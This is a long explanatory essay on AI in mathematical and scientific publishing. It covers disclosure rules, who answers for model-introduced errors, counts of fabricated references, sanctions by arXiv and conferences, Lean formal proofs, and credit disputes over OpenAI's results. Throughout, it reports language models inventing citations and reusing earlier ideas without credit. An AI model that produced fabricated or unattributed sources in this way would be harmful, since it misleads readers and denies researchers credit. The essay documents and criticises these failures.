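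Turner is right that no journal can detect every omission, but journals ask about financial conflicts of interest despite the same problem. Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, makes this comparison for JMIR Publications, a publisher of medical journals. She adds that an author can easily disclose at the start but may struggle to explain an omission that comes to light later. A compulsory question makes nondisclosure harder to excuse even if nobody checks the answers. An author who says nothing can claim to have forgotten, but one who writes "no AI" after using a model to prove a lemma has made a false statement, probably with the knowledge of co-authors.

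His point about suspicion is harder to answer, because a rule can't stop referees from marking honest papers down. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences which use AI reviewers could require the disclosure statement but hide it from those reviewers. With the invented numbers, that would reduce the penalty for disclosure at once, even before most authors disclosed. Hiding the statement from human referees is less attractive in mathematics, because they wouldn't be warned which lemma to check hardest. A journal could instead ask referees for a first opinion on the importance of the result, then show them the statement before they check the proof.

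Springer has told the editorial board De Bie serves on that it will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026. This will be a large test of mandatory disclosure. The rule makes everybody disclose at the same time, which is how to solve a coordination problem. If Wick's diagnosis is correct, most authors should then describe their use in some detail and find that it does them little harm. If the chance of detection is too low to matter, editors can expect many statements like the one that 95 groups of authors sent to ICLR.

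## Who answers for errors a model introduces

The 95 groups of authors who sent ICLR the same statement also accepted responsibility for their papers in the same words. "We take full responsibility" can mean that authors have checked the work, that they will answer questions and correct mistakes, or that they accept the blame and any penalty if something is wrong, and they can do any one of these without the others.

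Suppose that a postdoc, a student and a professor sign a paper on map colouring in which a model proved one lemma. The postdoc checks the proof line by line, then leaves for a job at a bank and stops reading her university email. The student never reads the lemma, but when a reader reports a missing case, he replies the same day, repairs the argument and posts a correction. The professor hasn't read it either and has no time to discuss it, but he accepts without complaint when a journal bars all three from submitting for a year. Only the postdoc's check could have kept the mistake out of the paper, and she missed it. The student's reply helped everyone who wanted to use the lemma. The professor's penalty neither prevented the mistake nor helped those readers, though it may make him read the next paper before he signs it.

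Most rules combine these duties. The London Mathematical Society tells authors to check their articles before submission, especially if they used generative AI, and reminds them that they take full responsibility as named authors. Pennock is more specific, saying that scientists who use AI research agents should oversee them carefully, disclose what the agents contributed, and address questions and concerns from other scientists and the public.

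### Four kinds of error

A fabricated reference cites a work that doesn't exist or gives invented details of a real one. Models produce them because they can write text that looks like a citation without looking anything up. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the computing education literature, describes a reference with a real title and the correct venue but entirely wrong authors. The people named are prominent in the field but had published nothing together that year. Such a reference might look familiar to a reader who knows the field, but anyone who looks it up will find the error in a minute.

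A gap in a proof can take years to find. In 1879 the English barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof of what is now the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. At the hardest step he swapped colours along two chains of countries at once. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood showed in 1890 that each swap works on its own but one can make the other fail. A language model can produce a similar gap in minutes, and it can be just as hard to notice from the writing.

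Readers have even less chance of noticing wrong code or a wrong analysis, because they usually see only the result. In its first version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in AI survey papers were "phantom". That figure was far too high because of the way the researchers had extracted and classified the citations. When they went back to the source files of 50 surveys, they found a rate of about 0.14%. Any program can go wrong like this, whether a person or a model wrote it.

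A paper can also overstate its claims without any mistakes in its proofs, code or tables. Authors might test a colouring program on maps of up to 40 countries, then have a model draft an abstract in which the program "works for all maps". The authors are best placed to compare that sentence with what they did, but it makes their work look better, so they may be slow to question it.

### Counting fabricated references

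Researchers have counted fabricated references on a large scale because they can look up whether a cited work exists. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. *Testing Our Foundations* checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed 30 as fabricated. ACL ran an automated check on papers it had accepted for 2026, and senior members of its programme committee reviewed every flagged citation. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a sarcastically titled post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reports an independent analysis of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

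*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who checked references in about 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, an open-access archive of biomedical research. For the 97.1 million references with a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or a PubMed number, they looked up the identifier and compared the record with the citation. If the two disagreed, they searched the main scholarly databases for the cited title, and they counted the reference as fabricated only if they couldn't find it. They validated the results by hand.

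| Papers examined | Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|---|
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 2024–2025 | Nearly 300, half of them at EMNLP 2025 |
| NeurIPS, accepted papers | 2025 | At least 53 |
| ACL, accepted papers | 2026 | More than 100 |
| Computing education | 2025–2026 | 14 |
| PubMed Central | January 2023 to February 2026 | 2,810 |

Fabricated references are rare but increasing quickly. In PubMed Central, about one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. At SIGCSE TS, a large computing education conference, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

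Zhao and colleagues, whose study Badalova and Mayr also summarise, used a looser method and got far higher figures. They searched scholarly databases for the title of each reference in four archives. Some real references always fail to match because databases omit obscure works, so they measured the failure rate before language models became common and attributed only the rise since then to fabrication. For 2025, they estimated that 0.39% of references were fabricated on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a server mostly for social science and law. Their estimates total about 147,000 fabricated references that year.

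The two studies' estimates for PubMed Central differ widely. Papers in the *Lancet* audit averaged about 50 references. For papers of that length, Zhao and colleagues' rate means one fabricated reference for every seven or eight papers in 2025, while Topaz and colleagues found roughly one for every 320. Topaz and colleagues didn't check the 28 million references without an identifier, where fabrications are probably more common, so the *Lancet* figure is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues may have counted some real works as fabricated because databases had not indexed them. Neither study proves that a model invented any particular reference, and Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate manipulation and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers, as possible causes.

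Automated reference checkers can't settle individual cases. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which had real problems. RefChecker caught 32 of those but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged only 20 but missed 15 of the faulty ones.

False alarms matter more when fabrications are rare. If 25 of 10,000 references were fabricated, which is close to Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central, RefChecker would catch 24 of them at the error rates from the test. It would also wrongly flag about 5,000 real references, so only about one flag in 200 would be correct. The test was small, so the true error rates could be quite different, but no conference could reject papers based on such flags alone.

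### What happened to the papers

ICLR 2026 used a similar checker on its submissions. The checker made mistakes, such as flagging papers whose authors had translated a non-English title into English, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper, according to the conference's retrospective (ICLR, 2026). The conference rejected every paper with a confirmed fabricated reference, regardless of its other merits, and let authors appeal. In total, it rejected 779 submissions without a full review for procedural and content violations, and it attributes the high number partly to fabricated references.

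Authors at ACL 2026 had more to lose, because referees had already recommended their papers and some authors may have booked travel. ACL rejected more than 100 accepted papers during its final checks. Its programme chairs expressed regret but argued that an invented citation compromises the whole document. The association's executive later decided that the affected papers must go through normal resubmission, so authors lost their place at the conference but could still try to publish the work.

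The fabricated references in the NeurIPS 2025 papers probably came to light after the conference. The NeurIPS board replied that the content of such papers was not necessarily invalid. *machine learning research is not serious research* takes this reply as a sign that the board didn't know what to do, and asks whether the default should be retraction or correction. NeurIPS has since become firmer. NeurIPS (2026) states that fabricated citations violate its Code of Conduct and that authors must ensure all content is correct, including text and figures that a tool produced.

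After the 17% error in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, the researchers withdrew the figure, explained how it had arisen, and published their code, the outcome for each reference, and a guide linking the new results to the old ones. They had not checked well enough the first time, but they answered for the mistake very thoroughly.

### Sanctions now in force

The penalty most relevant to mathematicians is arXiv's. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a paper containing "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include fabricated references and leftover comments from the model to its user, such as a note that "the data in this table is illustrative". Authors can still use models to draft, edit and analyse. According to The Next Web,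 a section chair must confirm the evidence before arXiv imposes a ban, and authors can appeal.

Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described how the ban works to CERN Courier (2026) in July. An algorithm looks for suspect papers, and readers can report any that it misses. After the one-year ban, authors can ask for reinstatement. In some cases arXiv will then accept only peer-reviewed work, typically until the author has submitted three such papers. This is milder than the policy Dietterich announced, in which every ban came with a condition on later submissions. Sigurðsson presents the ban as enforcement of arXiv's existing standards.

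The large conferences on AI and language have their own penalties. EMNLP's appear in LINGUIST List's *2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing*, and EACL, ACL's European counterpart, has published a similar policy for 2027.

| Where | Cause | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Incontrovertible evidence of unchecked model output | One-year suspension, sometimes followed by a peer-review condition |
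| ICLR 2026 | A confirmed fabricated reference | Rejection, with an appeal |
| ACL 2026 | A citation to non-existent work, even in an accepted paper | Rejection, then normal resubmission |
| EMNLP 2026 | Fabricated citations | Rejection, and all authors may be ineligible for EMNLP 2026 and 2027 |
| EACL 2027 | Any reference that the committee cannot verify | Rejection, and all authors may be ineligible for EACL 2027 and 2028 |

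Reviewers can face penalties too. For its 2026 conference, ICLR warned them that it might reject their own submissions if they posted very poor reviews with false claims or fabricated references.

These sanctions apply to errors that are easy to prove, which are not always the most damaging. A mathematician who posts a false theorem after missing a gap in the proof faces no penalty from arXiv, but one who posts a correct theorem with one invented citation could be barred for a year. Dietterich's justification is that if authors didn't check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper." This is compatible with the NeurIPS board's view that the rest may still be valid, because an invented citation can leave a result true while removing a reason to believe the parts that readers can't check for themselves. That matters a great deal for a paper that reports experiments, and less for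 a written proof.

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. Sigurðsson concedes that detection tools soon become outdated, because models change and authors adapt. Fabricated references and leftover comments will probably become rarer as models get better at searching databases and cleaning up their output. Careless authors would then leave no such evidence, though their proofs might contain as many gaps as before.

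### Honest error, recklessness and misconduct

American federal rules on research misconduct cover fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. They exempt honest error. Recklessness means indifference to a known risk. The rules may not cover an invented citation, because it isn't an invented result, but their distinction between recklessness and honest error is useful for any error that a model introduces.

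Suppose again that a model's proof of a lemma misses a case. Authors who worked through the proof for a week and overlooked the gap made an honest error, and a correction is enough. Authors who pasted the proof into their paper without reading it were reckless, since they knew that models make such mistakes. Authors who noticed the gap and covered it with the word "clearly" deceived their readers, which is misconduct in any ordinary sense. The printed lemma could be identical in all three papers, so an editor has to find out how the authors worked. Authors who kept notes of their checks can much more easily show that their error was honest.

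Fabricated references are easier to judge, because checking whether a work exists takes a minute and researchers have known for years that models invent citations. An error can still have an innocent explanation if, for instance, a model altered a name while reformatting a correct bibliography. That could explain one wrong entry among sixty, but hardly the seven fabricated references that *Testing Our Foundations* found in a single paper from a 2025 conference.

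The conferences have not settled on how to treat carelessness. ICLR based its policy on an ethics code article that says researchers must not "deliberately make false or misleading claims", which doesn't fit an author who never looked at a false citation. ACL avoids the problem by declaring it equally unacceptable to invent a citation and to let an automated system generate one. Its rule is easy to apply, but it treats careless and dishonest authors alike.

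In June 2026 the publisher Frontiers argued that the research community should stop treating every AI-related issue as misconduct. *AI in research* (2026) points out that AI use is now normal while the boundaries of acceptable use remain unclear. This is a good argument about disclosure, because many researchers are unsure which uses to report, and an author who misjudges an unclear rule about translation hasn't deceived anybody. The argument is much weaker for fabricated references, because researchers know that the works in a bibliography have to exist.

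Journals and archives can also punish carelessness without calling it misconduct, as arXiv does. Sigurðsson uses the term "major academic misconduct" for adding an author to a paper without their knowledge, and arXiv would generally refer such cases to the institutions concerned. He describes the one-year suspension as enforcement. This division seems right. To suspend someone, arXiv only needs evidence that nobody checked the paper. A finding of misconduct can end a career, so it should require evidence of what the authors knew.

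### Five co-authors, one of whom used a model

Suppose five people write a paper, and one of them has a model draft the survey of earlier work without telling the others. The survey includes two references that don't exist. CERN Courier reports that arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, as long as everyone agreed to be on the paper, so all five could be suspended. They could also become ineligible for EACL or EMNLP.

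All five should help correct the paper, because they all published it. It is less clear whether all five deserve the penalty. The case for joint penalties is that the other four could have caught the error. Anyone can look up a reference, whatever their specialty, and checking 50 takes an hour or two. If each author risks a year's suspension, somebody will probably do it. An archive also has no practical way to find out which of the five used the model.

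This reasoning doesn't extend to every error. If the fifth author had used a model to prove a lemma in a field the other four don't know, they could not have found a gap in the proof however carefully they read it. A joint penalty would punish them for trusting a colleague, which everyone in a collaboration has to do. The other four are still at fault if they never asked how their colleague had found the proof, but if they asked and were lied to, only the colleague is at fault.

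arXiv makes an exception for very large teams. It would not suspend thousands of physicists because one of them posted an unchecked paper. It would leave the collaboration to identify that person and impose the main penalty, though arXiv might suspend them as well. Large collaborations have an internal procedure for clearing papers, so they can trace who bypassed it. A team of five can create something similar with a few emails before submission, in which each author lists the tools they used and one author confirms having opened every reference. If something goes wrong, the emails will show who misled whom.

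### A correct proof that its authors do not understand

Mathematicians have previously accepted a proof that no person could check by hand. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem, almost a century after Kempe's attempt. They showed that any counterexample would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and used a computer to show that none of them could occur in a smallest counterexample. The computation took more than a thousand hours, and many mathematicians were uneasy about a proof they couldn't read.

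Appel and Haken had not checked every case in their proof of the four color theorem themselves, but they had designed the method and knew what each computation established. They could therefore respond when people found mistakes. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, published an error in a part of the argument done by hand. Appel and Haken understood his objection, and they repaired this and other errors in a 1989 book. In the 1990s four other mathematicians wrote a simpler proof, which also needed a computer, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof.

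The precedent therefore covers authors who delegate a calculation and understand why its result proves the theorem, but not someone who asks a model for a proof and can't explain the argument. Such an author could have answered a letter from Schmidt only by consulting the model.

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, from September 2026, starts from the norm that authors should understand and verify their own arguments, then gives separate recommendations for two situations. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated result, that mathematician should post a preprint, submit the paper to a journal and give talks about it, as with any other theorem. If nobody understands the result yet, the AI company that produced it has other duties:

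- write up each proof in the style of an ordinary mathematics paper, with precise statements and a readable introduction, and search the literature for related ideas
- deposit it in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls and that records later changes
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- formalise the proof as far as possible, and state clearly which parts remain unformalised
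- explain how it chose the problem and, if it releases many results together, how many comparable problems its models failed to solve
- pay for the work that people must do to understand the result, while independent nonprofit institutions decide who gets the money

These duties replace what an ordinary author would do. Nobody at the company understands the argument well enough to vouch for it, so the formal proof takes the place of their checking. Nobody can answer readers' questions either, so the company publishes records of how the proof came about and pays experts to work out the answers. The group behind the recommendations doesn't regard this as a good arrangement, and it asks the companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other mathematicians can't use.

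A "clear plurality" of the more than 600 replies to the group's survey supported the recommendations, which is weaker than a majority. The survey also concerned one episode, in which OpenAI announced that it had many results without giving details, and some respondents may have been angrier at OpenAI than they would be about AI proofs in general.

The recommendations for proofs that nobody understands are also addressed only to AI companies. A graduate student with an ordinary subscription can end up with the same kind of proof, and can't fund a research programme to explain it. The norm for ordinary papers would rule out publishing it under the student's name alone. The student could study the proof until they understand it, find a co-author who does, or release it with a warning that no person has understood it. A formal proof would make the last option much more useful to others.

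### What a formal proof leaves for people to check

Lean checks every step of a formal proof, but not whether the formal statement means what the paper claims. People still have to compare the statement with the claim, and the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that formalisations can mislead because translating between computer code and human presentations of a concept is difficult.

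The four-colour theorem is a good example because its statement looks so simple. To formalise it, Gonthier had to define when two countries are neighbours. His definition excludes countries that touch only at a point, because otherwise a map of five countries meeting at one point, like slices of a pie, would need five colours and the theorem would be false. Counting them as neighbours by mistake would do little harm, because nobody can prove a false theorem. A definition that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If a formaliser accidentally allowed only countries with straight borders, for example, the program would accept a correct proof of a weaker theorem, and its report would look the same as for the full theorem.

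Two other mistakes can pass unnoticed. A theorem's hypotheses may contradict each other, so that no object satisfies them all. The theorem is then true but applies to nothing, like the claim that every square circle is blue. A formal proof may also assume an unproved claim, which is legitimate only if the authors disclose it.

Authors can guard against all of these without reading the whole proof. They can read the statement and every definition it uses, find at least one object that satisfies the hypotheses, and derive some simple known facts from the formal definitions to check that the definitions behave as expected. They should also have Lean list the assumptions the proof depends on. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* asks AI companies to publish a separate "challenge file" with each formal proof. The file contains only the statement, so a program can confirm that the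 proof proves exactly that statement. People then have to judge only the short file, though they must also trace its definitions back to the library it uses.

Checking that a formal theorem and its definitions say what they are meant to say is a small job compared with refereeing a long proof, but it takes someone who understands the subject. For example, someone who doesn't know what a corner of a map is can't tell whether a formal statement of the four colour theorem defines neighbouring countries correctly. Researchers who publish a formally verified proof therefore still need to understand the theorem, even if they don't understand the proof.

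### Whether checked correctness is enough

If Lean has accepted a proof and experts have confirmed the statement, it isn't obvious why it matters whether an author understands the argument. Gowers expects that nothing will then be left for a person to answer for. He is largely right for readers who only want to use the theorem in another proof. They need the statement to be true, and a formal proof is better evidence of that than the word of an author who understands the proof. The organisations that certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis didn't need him to have mastered the surrounding mathematics.

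But a paper usually contains claims beyond its theorems. Its introduction may explain why the problem is hard, which step overcomes the difficulty, and how the method might extend to other problems. Lean doesn't check these claims. If a model wrote them and the authors don't understand the proof, nobody has checked them, and a reader could spend six months on a suggested extension that the proof doesn't support.

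The Leiden group suggests that mathematical organisations could require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools find. This is reasonable for a journal, whose readers expect an explanation. But requiring such a description before any result is released would keep true theorems from people who could use them, possibly for years.

Authors who don't understand a proof can limit their claims to what they can answer for, as Alpöge did when he released only a short note with the Lean proof.

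## Missing credit for ideas a model reuses

A formal proof doesn't record where its ideas came from. Lean accepts a step whether the author invented it or borrowed it from an older paper, so a correct paper can still deny earlier researchers the credit they are due, which counts towards jobs and grants. Without a reference, readers also won't know to look for the older paper, which may explain the idea better or apply it more widely.

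Missing references are harder to catch than fabricated ones. A program can look up every work in a bibliography, but it can't look up a work that isn't listed. Suppose again that a model proves a lemma for the two mathematicians working on map colouring. They search MathSciNet for the lemma and find no earlier proof. But the model's argument depends on a trick that somebody published ten years ago in a paper on exam timetables. Only a reader who knows the timetabling literature will recognise the trick, and neither mathematician knows that literature.

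### Plagiarism, rediscovery and carelessness

Plagiarism means presenting someone else's idea as one's own while knowing where it came from. Independent rediscovery happens when an author works out an idea without having met it before. This is common in mathematics and not shameful, though the author should cite the earlier paper on learning of it. A careless author doesn't know the source, or has forgotten it, but would have found it with a reasonable search. The paper can look the same in all three cases, because they differ in what the author knew and how hard they looked.

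Language models complicate this because a company may have trained its model on the timetable paper, while the user has never heard of it. If the model then suggests the paper's trick, the user has neither plagiarised nor rediscovered it. The model may have reproduced the trick or assembled it from more basic material, and the output seldom shows which.

In May 2026, mathematicians examined OpenAI's solution of the unit-distance problem and recognised very similar ideas in the literature that the proof did not credit, the mathematician Melanie Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. She said that if a person had known those results and left them out, it would be "professional malpractice". It is hard to tell whether a model knew them, because nobody can question it about what it remembered.

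Authors can decide what to cite without settling that question. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* asks AI companies to cite the paper that first introduced an idea even if their model found the idea independently, as mathematicians already expect of each other. The reason for a missing citation matters only for deciding how much blame someone deserves.

Sometimes the uncredited work is the whole result. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Olson (2025) recounts in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had only returned answers that were already online, and that the post has since disappeared. Finding forgotten solutions is useful, but calling it a discovery was embarrassing.

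### OpenAI's ten results

The ten results that OpenAI released on 1 August 2026 filled nearly 250 pages and ranged from coding theory to quantum complexity. According to OpenAI, the model that found the arguments also helped people write the manuscripts, then wrote a Lean proof of each result. The company also published the model's account of its thinking for every solution. It said there had been no progress on the main result for any of the problems in at least a decade, but specialists disputed this within days.

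One complaint concerned an OpenAI paper on sphere packing, the problem of how densely equal balls can fill a space. The paper improved the best known upper limit on the density in a thousand dimensions or more. Howlett reports that the proof depends on an argument that the paper presented as its own, although Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published it in 2016. Miller accused OpenAI of deliberately and systematically "running roughshod" over earlier work, and said this pointed to research misconduct.

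The other complaint concerned groups, which are sets of objects with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate every finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. For more than 25 years nobody had found a group without this property, and OpenAI's paper showed that one exists.

That proof relies on two earlier results. Gábor Kun of the Rényi Institute in Budapest showed that the finite graphs approximating certain groups split, after a negligible change, into well-connected pieces called expanders. Kun and Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology then worked out what follows if the graph in a good approximation is a single expander. Astra's argument added a new way to match the pieces and extract one expander, so that the Kun–Thom theorem applies. A suitable copy of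 Thompson's group V then contradicts the theorem's conclusion. Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

The sphere-packing complaint is more serious than the soficity one because the credit was missing from the paper itself. The Rényi Institute (2026), which had every reason to protect Kun's credit, noted on 4 August that OpenAI's soficity manuscript names both results as its principal inputs. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Howlett that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas, and he blamed the company's publicity for ignoring them. The main fault in the soficity case was therefore the announcement's claim that the field had been stuck.

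Miller's charge of misconduct needs more evidence than a missing reference. The omission suggests that nobody searched well enough, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI recognised his argument and hid it. Carelessness is harder to excuse, though, because Wood had described the same fault in OpenAI's previous result in May, so by August the company had good reason to expect its models to leave out sources.

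An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and planned "small updates" that week, in line with academic practice. OpenAI reworded the claim about a decade without progress, and Weisstein's encyclopedia entry on soficity dates the revised paper to 6 August. But for a reader of the sphere-packing chapter, one added reference would be more than a small update, because it would change who they think invented the central argument.

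Mathematicians meanwhile treated the soficity proof as they would any other. By 20 August, Kun and Thom had written their own paper on further non-sofic groups.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A month later OpenAI was in a worse dispute, involving unpublished work as well as published papers. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowing up. In the official statement, a smooth outside force may push the fluid.

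Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years on this route. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they layered infinitely many well-behaved solutions into a flow that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but their combined force was too rough to meet the official conditions.

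Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating privately, set out to make the force smooth. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and late on 7 September they announced a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Twelve hours later, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the full Navier–Stokes problem, also with a smooth force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began its effort on 1 September, when its researchers heard rumours that two of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours.

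Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math’s grand challenges*, reports Buckmaster's account of what happened between the two sides. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives the reply of Sébastien Bubeck, who led the project at OpenAI. No independent body has checked either account of the private calls.

| Issue | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's or Bubeck's account |
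|---|---|---|
| The approach | OpenAI reached its proof by the same line of attack as he and Alpöge, after hearing of their progress | Neither the researchers nor the agents saw the pair's work before its release, and the proofs differ significantly |
| Private drafts | The pair put all their drafts into Codex. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them and got no answer | Nobody accessed specific user data for this problem |
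| Authorship | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge's name removed | Bubeck never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work |

The debt to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa is the easiest part to judge because their papers were public. Buckmaster credited them with the basic idea and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. The mathematician Riehl (2026), relying on her memory and an internet archive, wrote that OpenAI's first version did not cite them. She said the company replaced it on the day of the announcement with a version one page longer.

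OpenAI has a stronger case regarding Buckmaster and Alpöge. Its agents had solved the Euler problem without any outside force, a different result from the pair's. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* nevertheless describes the company's Navier–Stokes proof as using a similar method to theirs. A leak could explain the similarity, but it isn't the only possible explanation. OpenAI had given separate groups of agents every version of the official problem, including those with a force. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the older papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, as Buckmaster and Alpöge had. If so, the similarity is a strong reason to cite those papers but weak evidence that anyone read private drafts.

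OpenAI's statements about those drafts changed within two days. On 8 September it wrote that it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. The following evening, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company told the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the last two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training. Those two months cover the pair's rapid progress from mid-August but not the earlier part of the project, which took most of a year. Buckmaster said that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data and wasn't accusing anyone.

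Outsiders can't check either statement. TNW suggests the answer depends on which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on data from them, and what the agents' logs contain. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI does not train on business customers' conversations by default, but people with personal accounts have to opt out.

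The dispute also revived a question about soficity. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* reports that Thom and a colleague discussed how to match expanders with ChatGPT in the months before Astra solved that step. Thom asked OpenAI whether the model had been trained on those conversations or could access them. Mark Sellke of OpenAI replied, "that did not happen." Thom called that reply dishonest after reading the company's more cautious wording about Navier–Stokes. His suspicion remains an allegation, and the model could have reached the same solution from Kun and Thom's published work.

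The two accounts agree that there was a proposal for a paper on OpenAI's proof that would list Buckmaster as an author but not Alpöge. Bubeck says that Buckmaster was meant to lead a rewrite of the proof, and that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author on OpenAI's work. During the same call, Bubeck asked Buckmaster why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster took this as a threat, and Bubeck later apologised for what he called an "extremely poor choice of words".

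Either version is awkward for OpenAI, which had argued in August that naming a human author for an AI's proof would be a misrepresentation. The offer makes sense if Buckmaster was meant to study the proof and write an explanation of it, as mathematicians did for the unit-distance problem. But Alpöge could have earned authorship the same way, whoever employed him. Neither would have earned it by being close to a solution. OpenAI did recognise the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force, and said it would not claim the prize.

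### When the earlier work is unpublished

The same suspicion could arise in other sciences. Suppose a biology team finds a new kind of enzyme by searching public DNA databases and uses a commercial model to analyse it. Before the team publishes, the company that sells the model announces that its own agents have found the same enzyme.

Coincidence would be easier to believe in that case than in mathematics. The enzyme's genes were already in the databases, and two teams that search the same data well may find the same thing. A long proof involves more choices, so a close match between two proofs is more suspicious. The company also couldn't have found the team's work in the literature, because the team hadn't published it. The fair remedy is to acknowledge unpublished work as concurrent once it comes to light. Dated records of the prompts would help settle who knew what, and the company holds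 most of them.

### Who should search for the sources

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* leaves human authors responsible for citations. Because models often attribute ideas poorly, it asks authors to make a "proactive effort" to find the sources that made a result possible, and to say in the paper when they can't attribute an idea satisfactorily.

It is fair to ask this of someone who takes credit for a paper. The map-colouring authors could ask the model which papers its argument resembles, read those papers, and search for the trick as well as the lemma. They could also send the proof to a specialist, who might recognise the trick in minutes. If they still find no source, a note under the lemma could read: "A model found this proof. We searched for the argument in step 4 and asked two colleagues, but we cannot rule out an earlier source."

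The rule works less well when a company publishes a proof and names no human author. The Leiden group wants mathematicians' collaborations with industry to meet the same standards as everyone else. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* says AI companies should search the literature thoroughly before release rather than leave this to mathematicians afterwards. It adds that companies whose models can't match the attribution expected of people must still do the best they can.

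Companies have the strongest duty because they choose the problem and the release date, and they can afford the search. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computation for Navier–Stokes. Bubeck says his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and so couldn't have contributed to the mathematics. He meant this as evidence that the model had worked alone, but it is also why the company needed an outside specialist in fluid singularities to read the proof before release, since that person would have known whose method it resembled.

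In practice, volunteers do much of the search. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts about 372 problems, and within a day it withdrew three because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). On 24 October Terence Tao announced a shared repository where mathematicians can annotate and revise these manuscripts. According to Torres, the project invites people by specialty and deals with incomplete citations and unclear proofs.

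The community is good at finding uncredited ideas because the people most likely to recognise such an idea are those who had it, as Miller did. But if each manuscript took a day to check, one specialist would need about three years to check all 722. A system that relies on complaints also favours people with the standing to be heard. A journalist will call a professor whose argument has turned up in a famous result, but probably not a doctoral student whose lemma has turned up in an obscure manuscript. Sorting the manuscripts by specialty gives that student a better chance, since someone in the same small field may read the proof and recognise the lemma. Even so, the volunteers are doing a search that OpenAI could have paid for before it released anything.

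## Papers written entirely by a model

Specialists can check OpenAI's 722 manuscripts by reading the proofs in them. People have also let models write whole papers in machine learning, physics and other sciences. These papers report experiments or long calculations, which are much harder to check by reading, and their quality has depended heavily on who chose the problem and who checked the answer.

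### The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, developed The AI Scientist with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The program uses existing language models to carry out every stage of a machine learning project. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that after a user names a subfield, the model proposes ideas and discards any that closely resemble papers in a scholarly database. It then writes code, runs experiments and keeps notes on the results. Finally, it fills in a conference template section by section and searches for references in 20 rounds.

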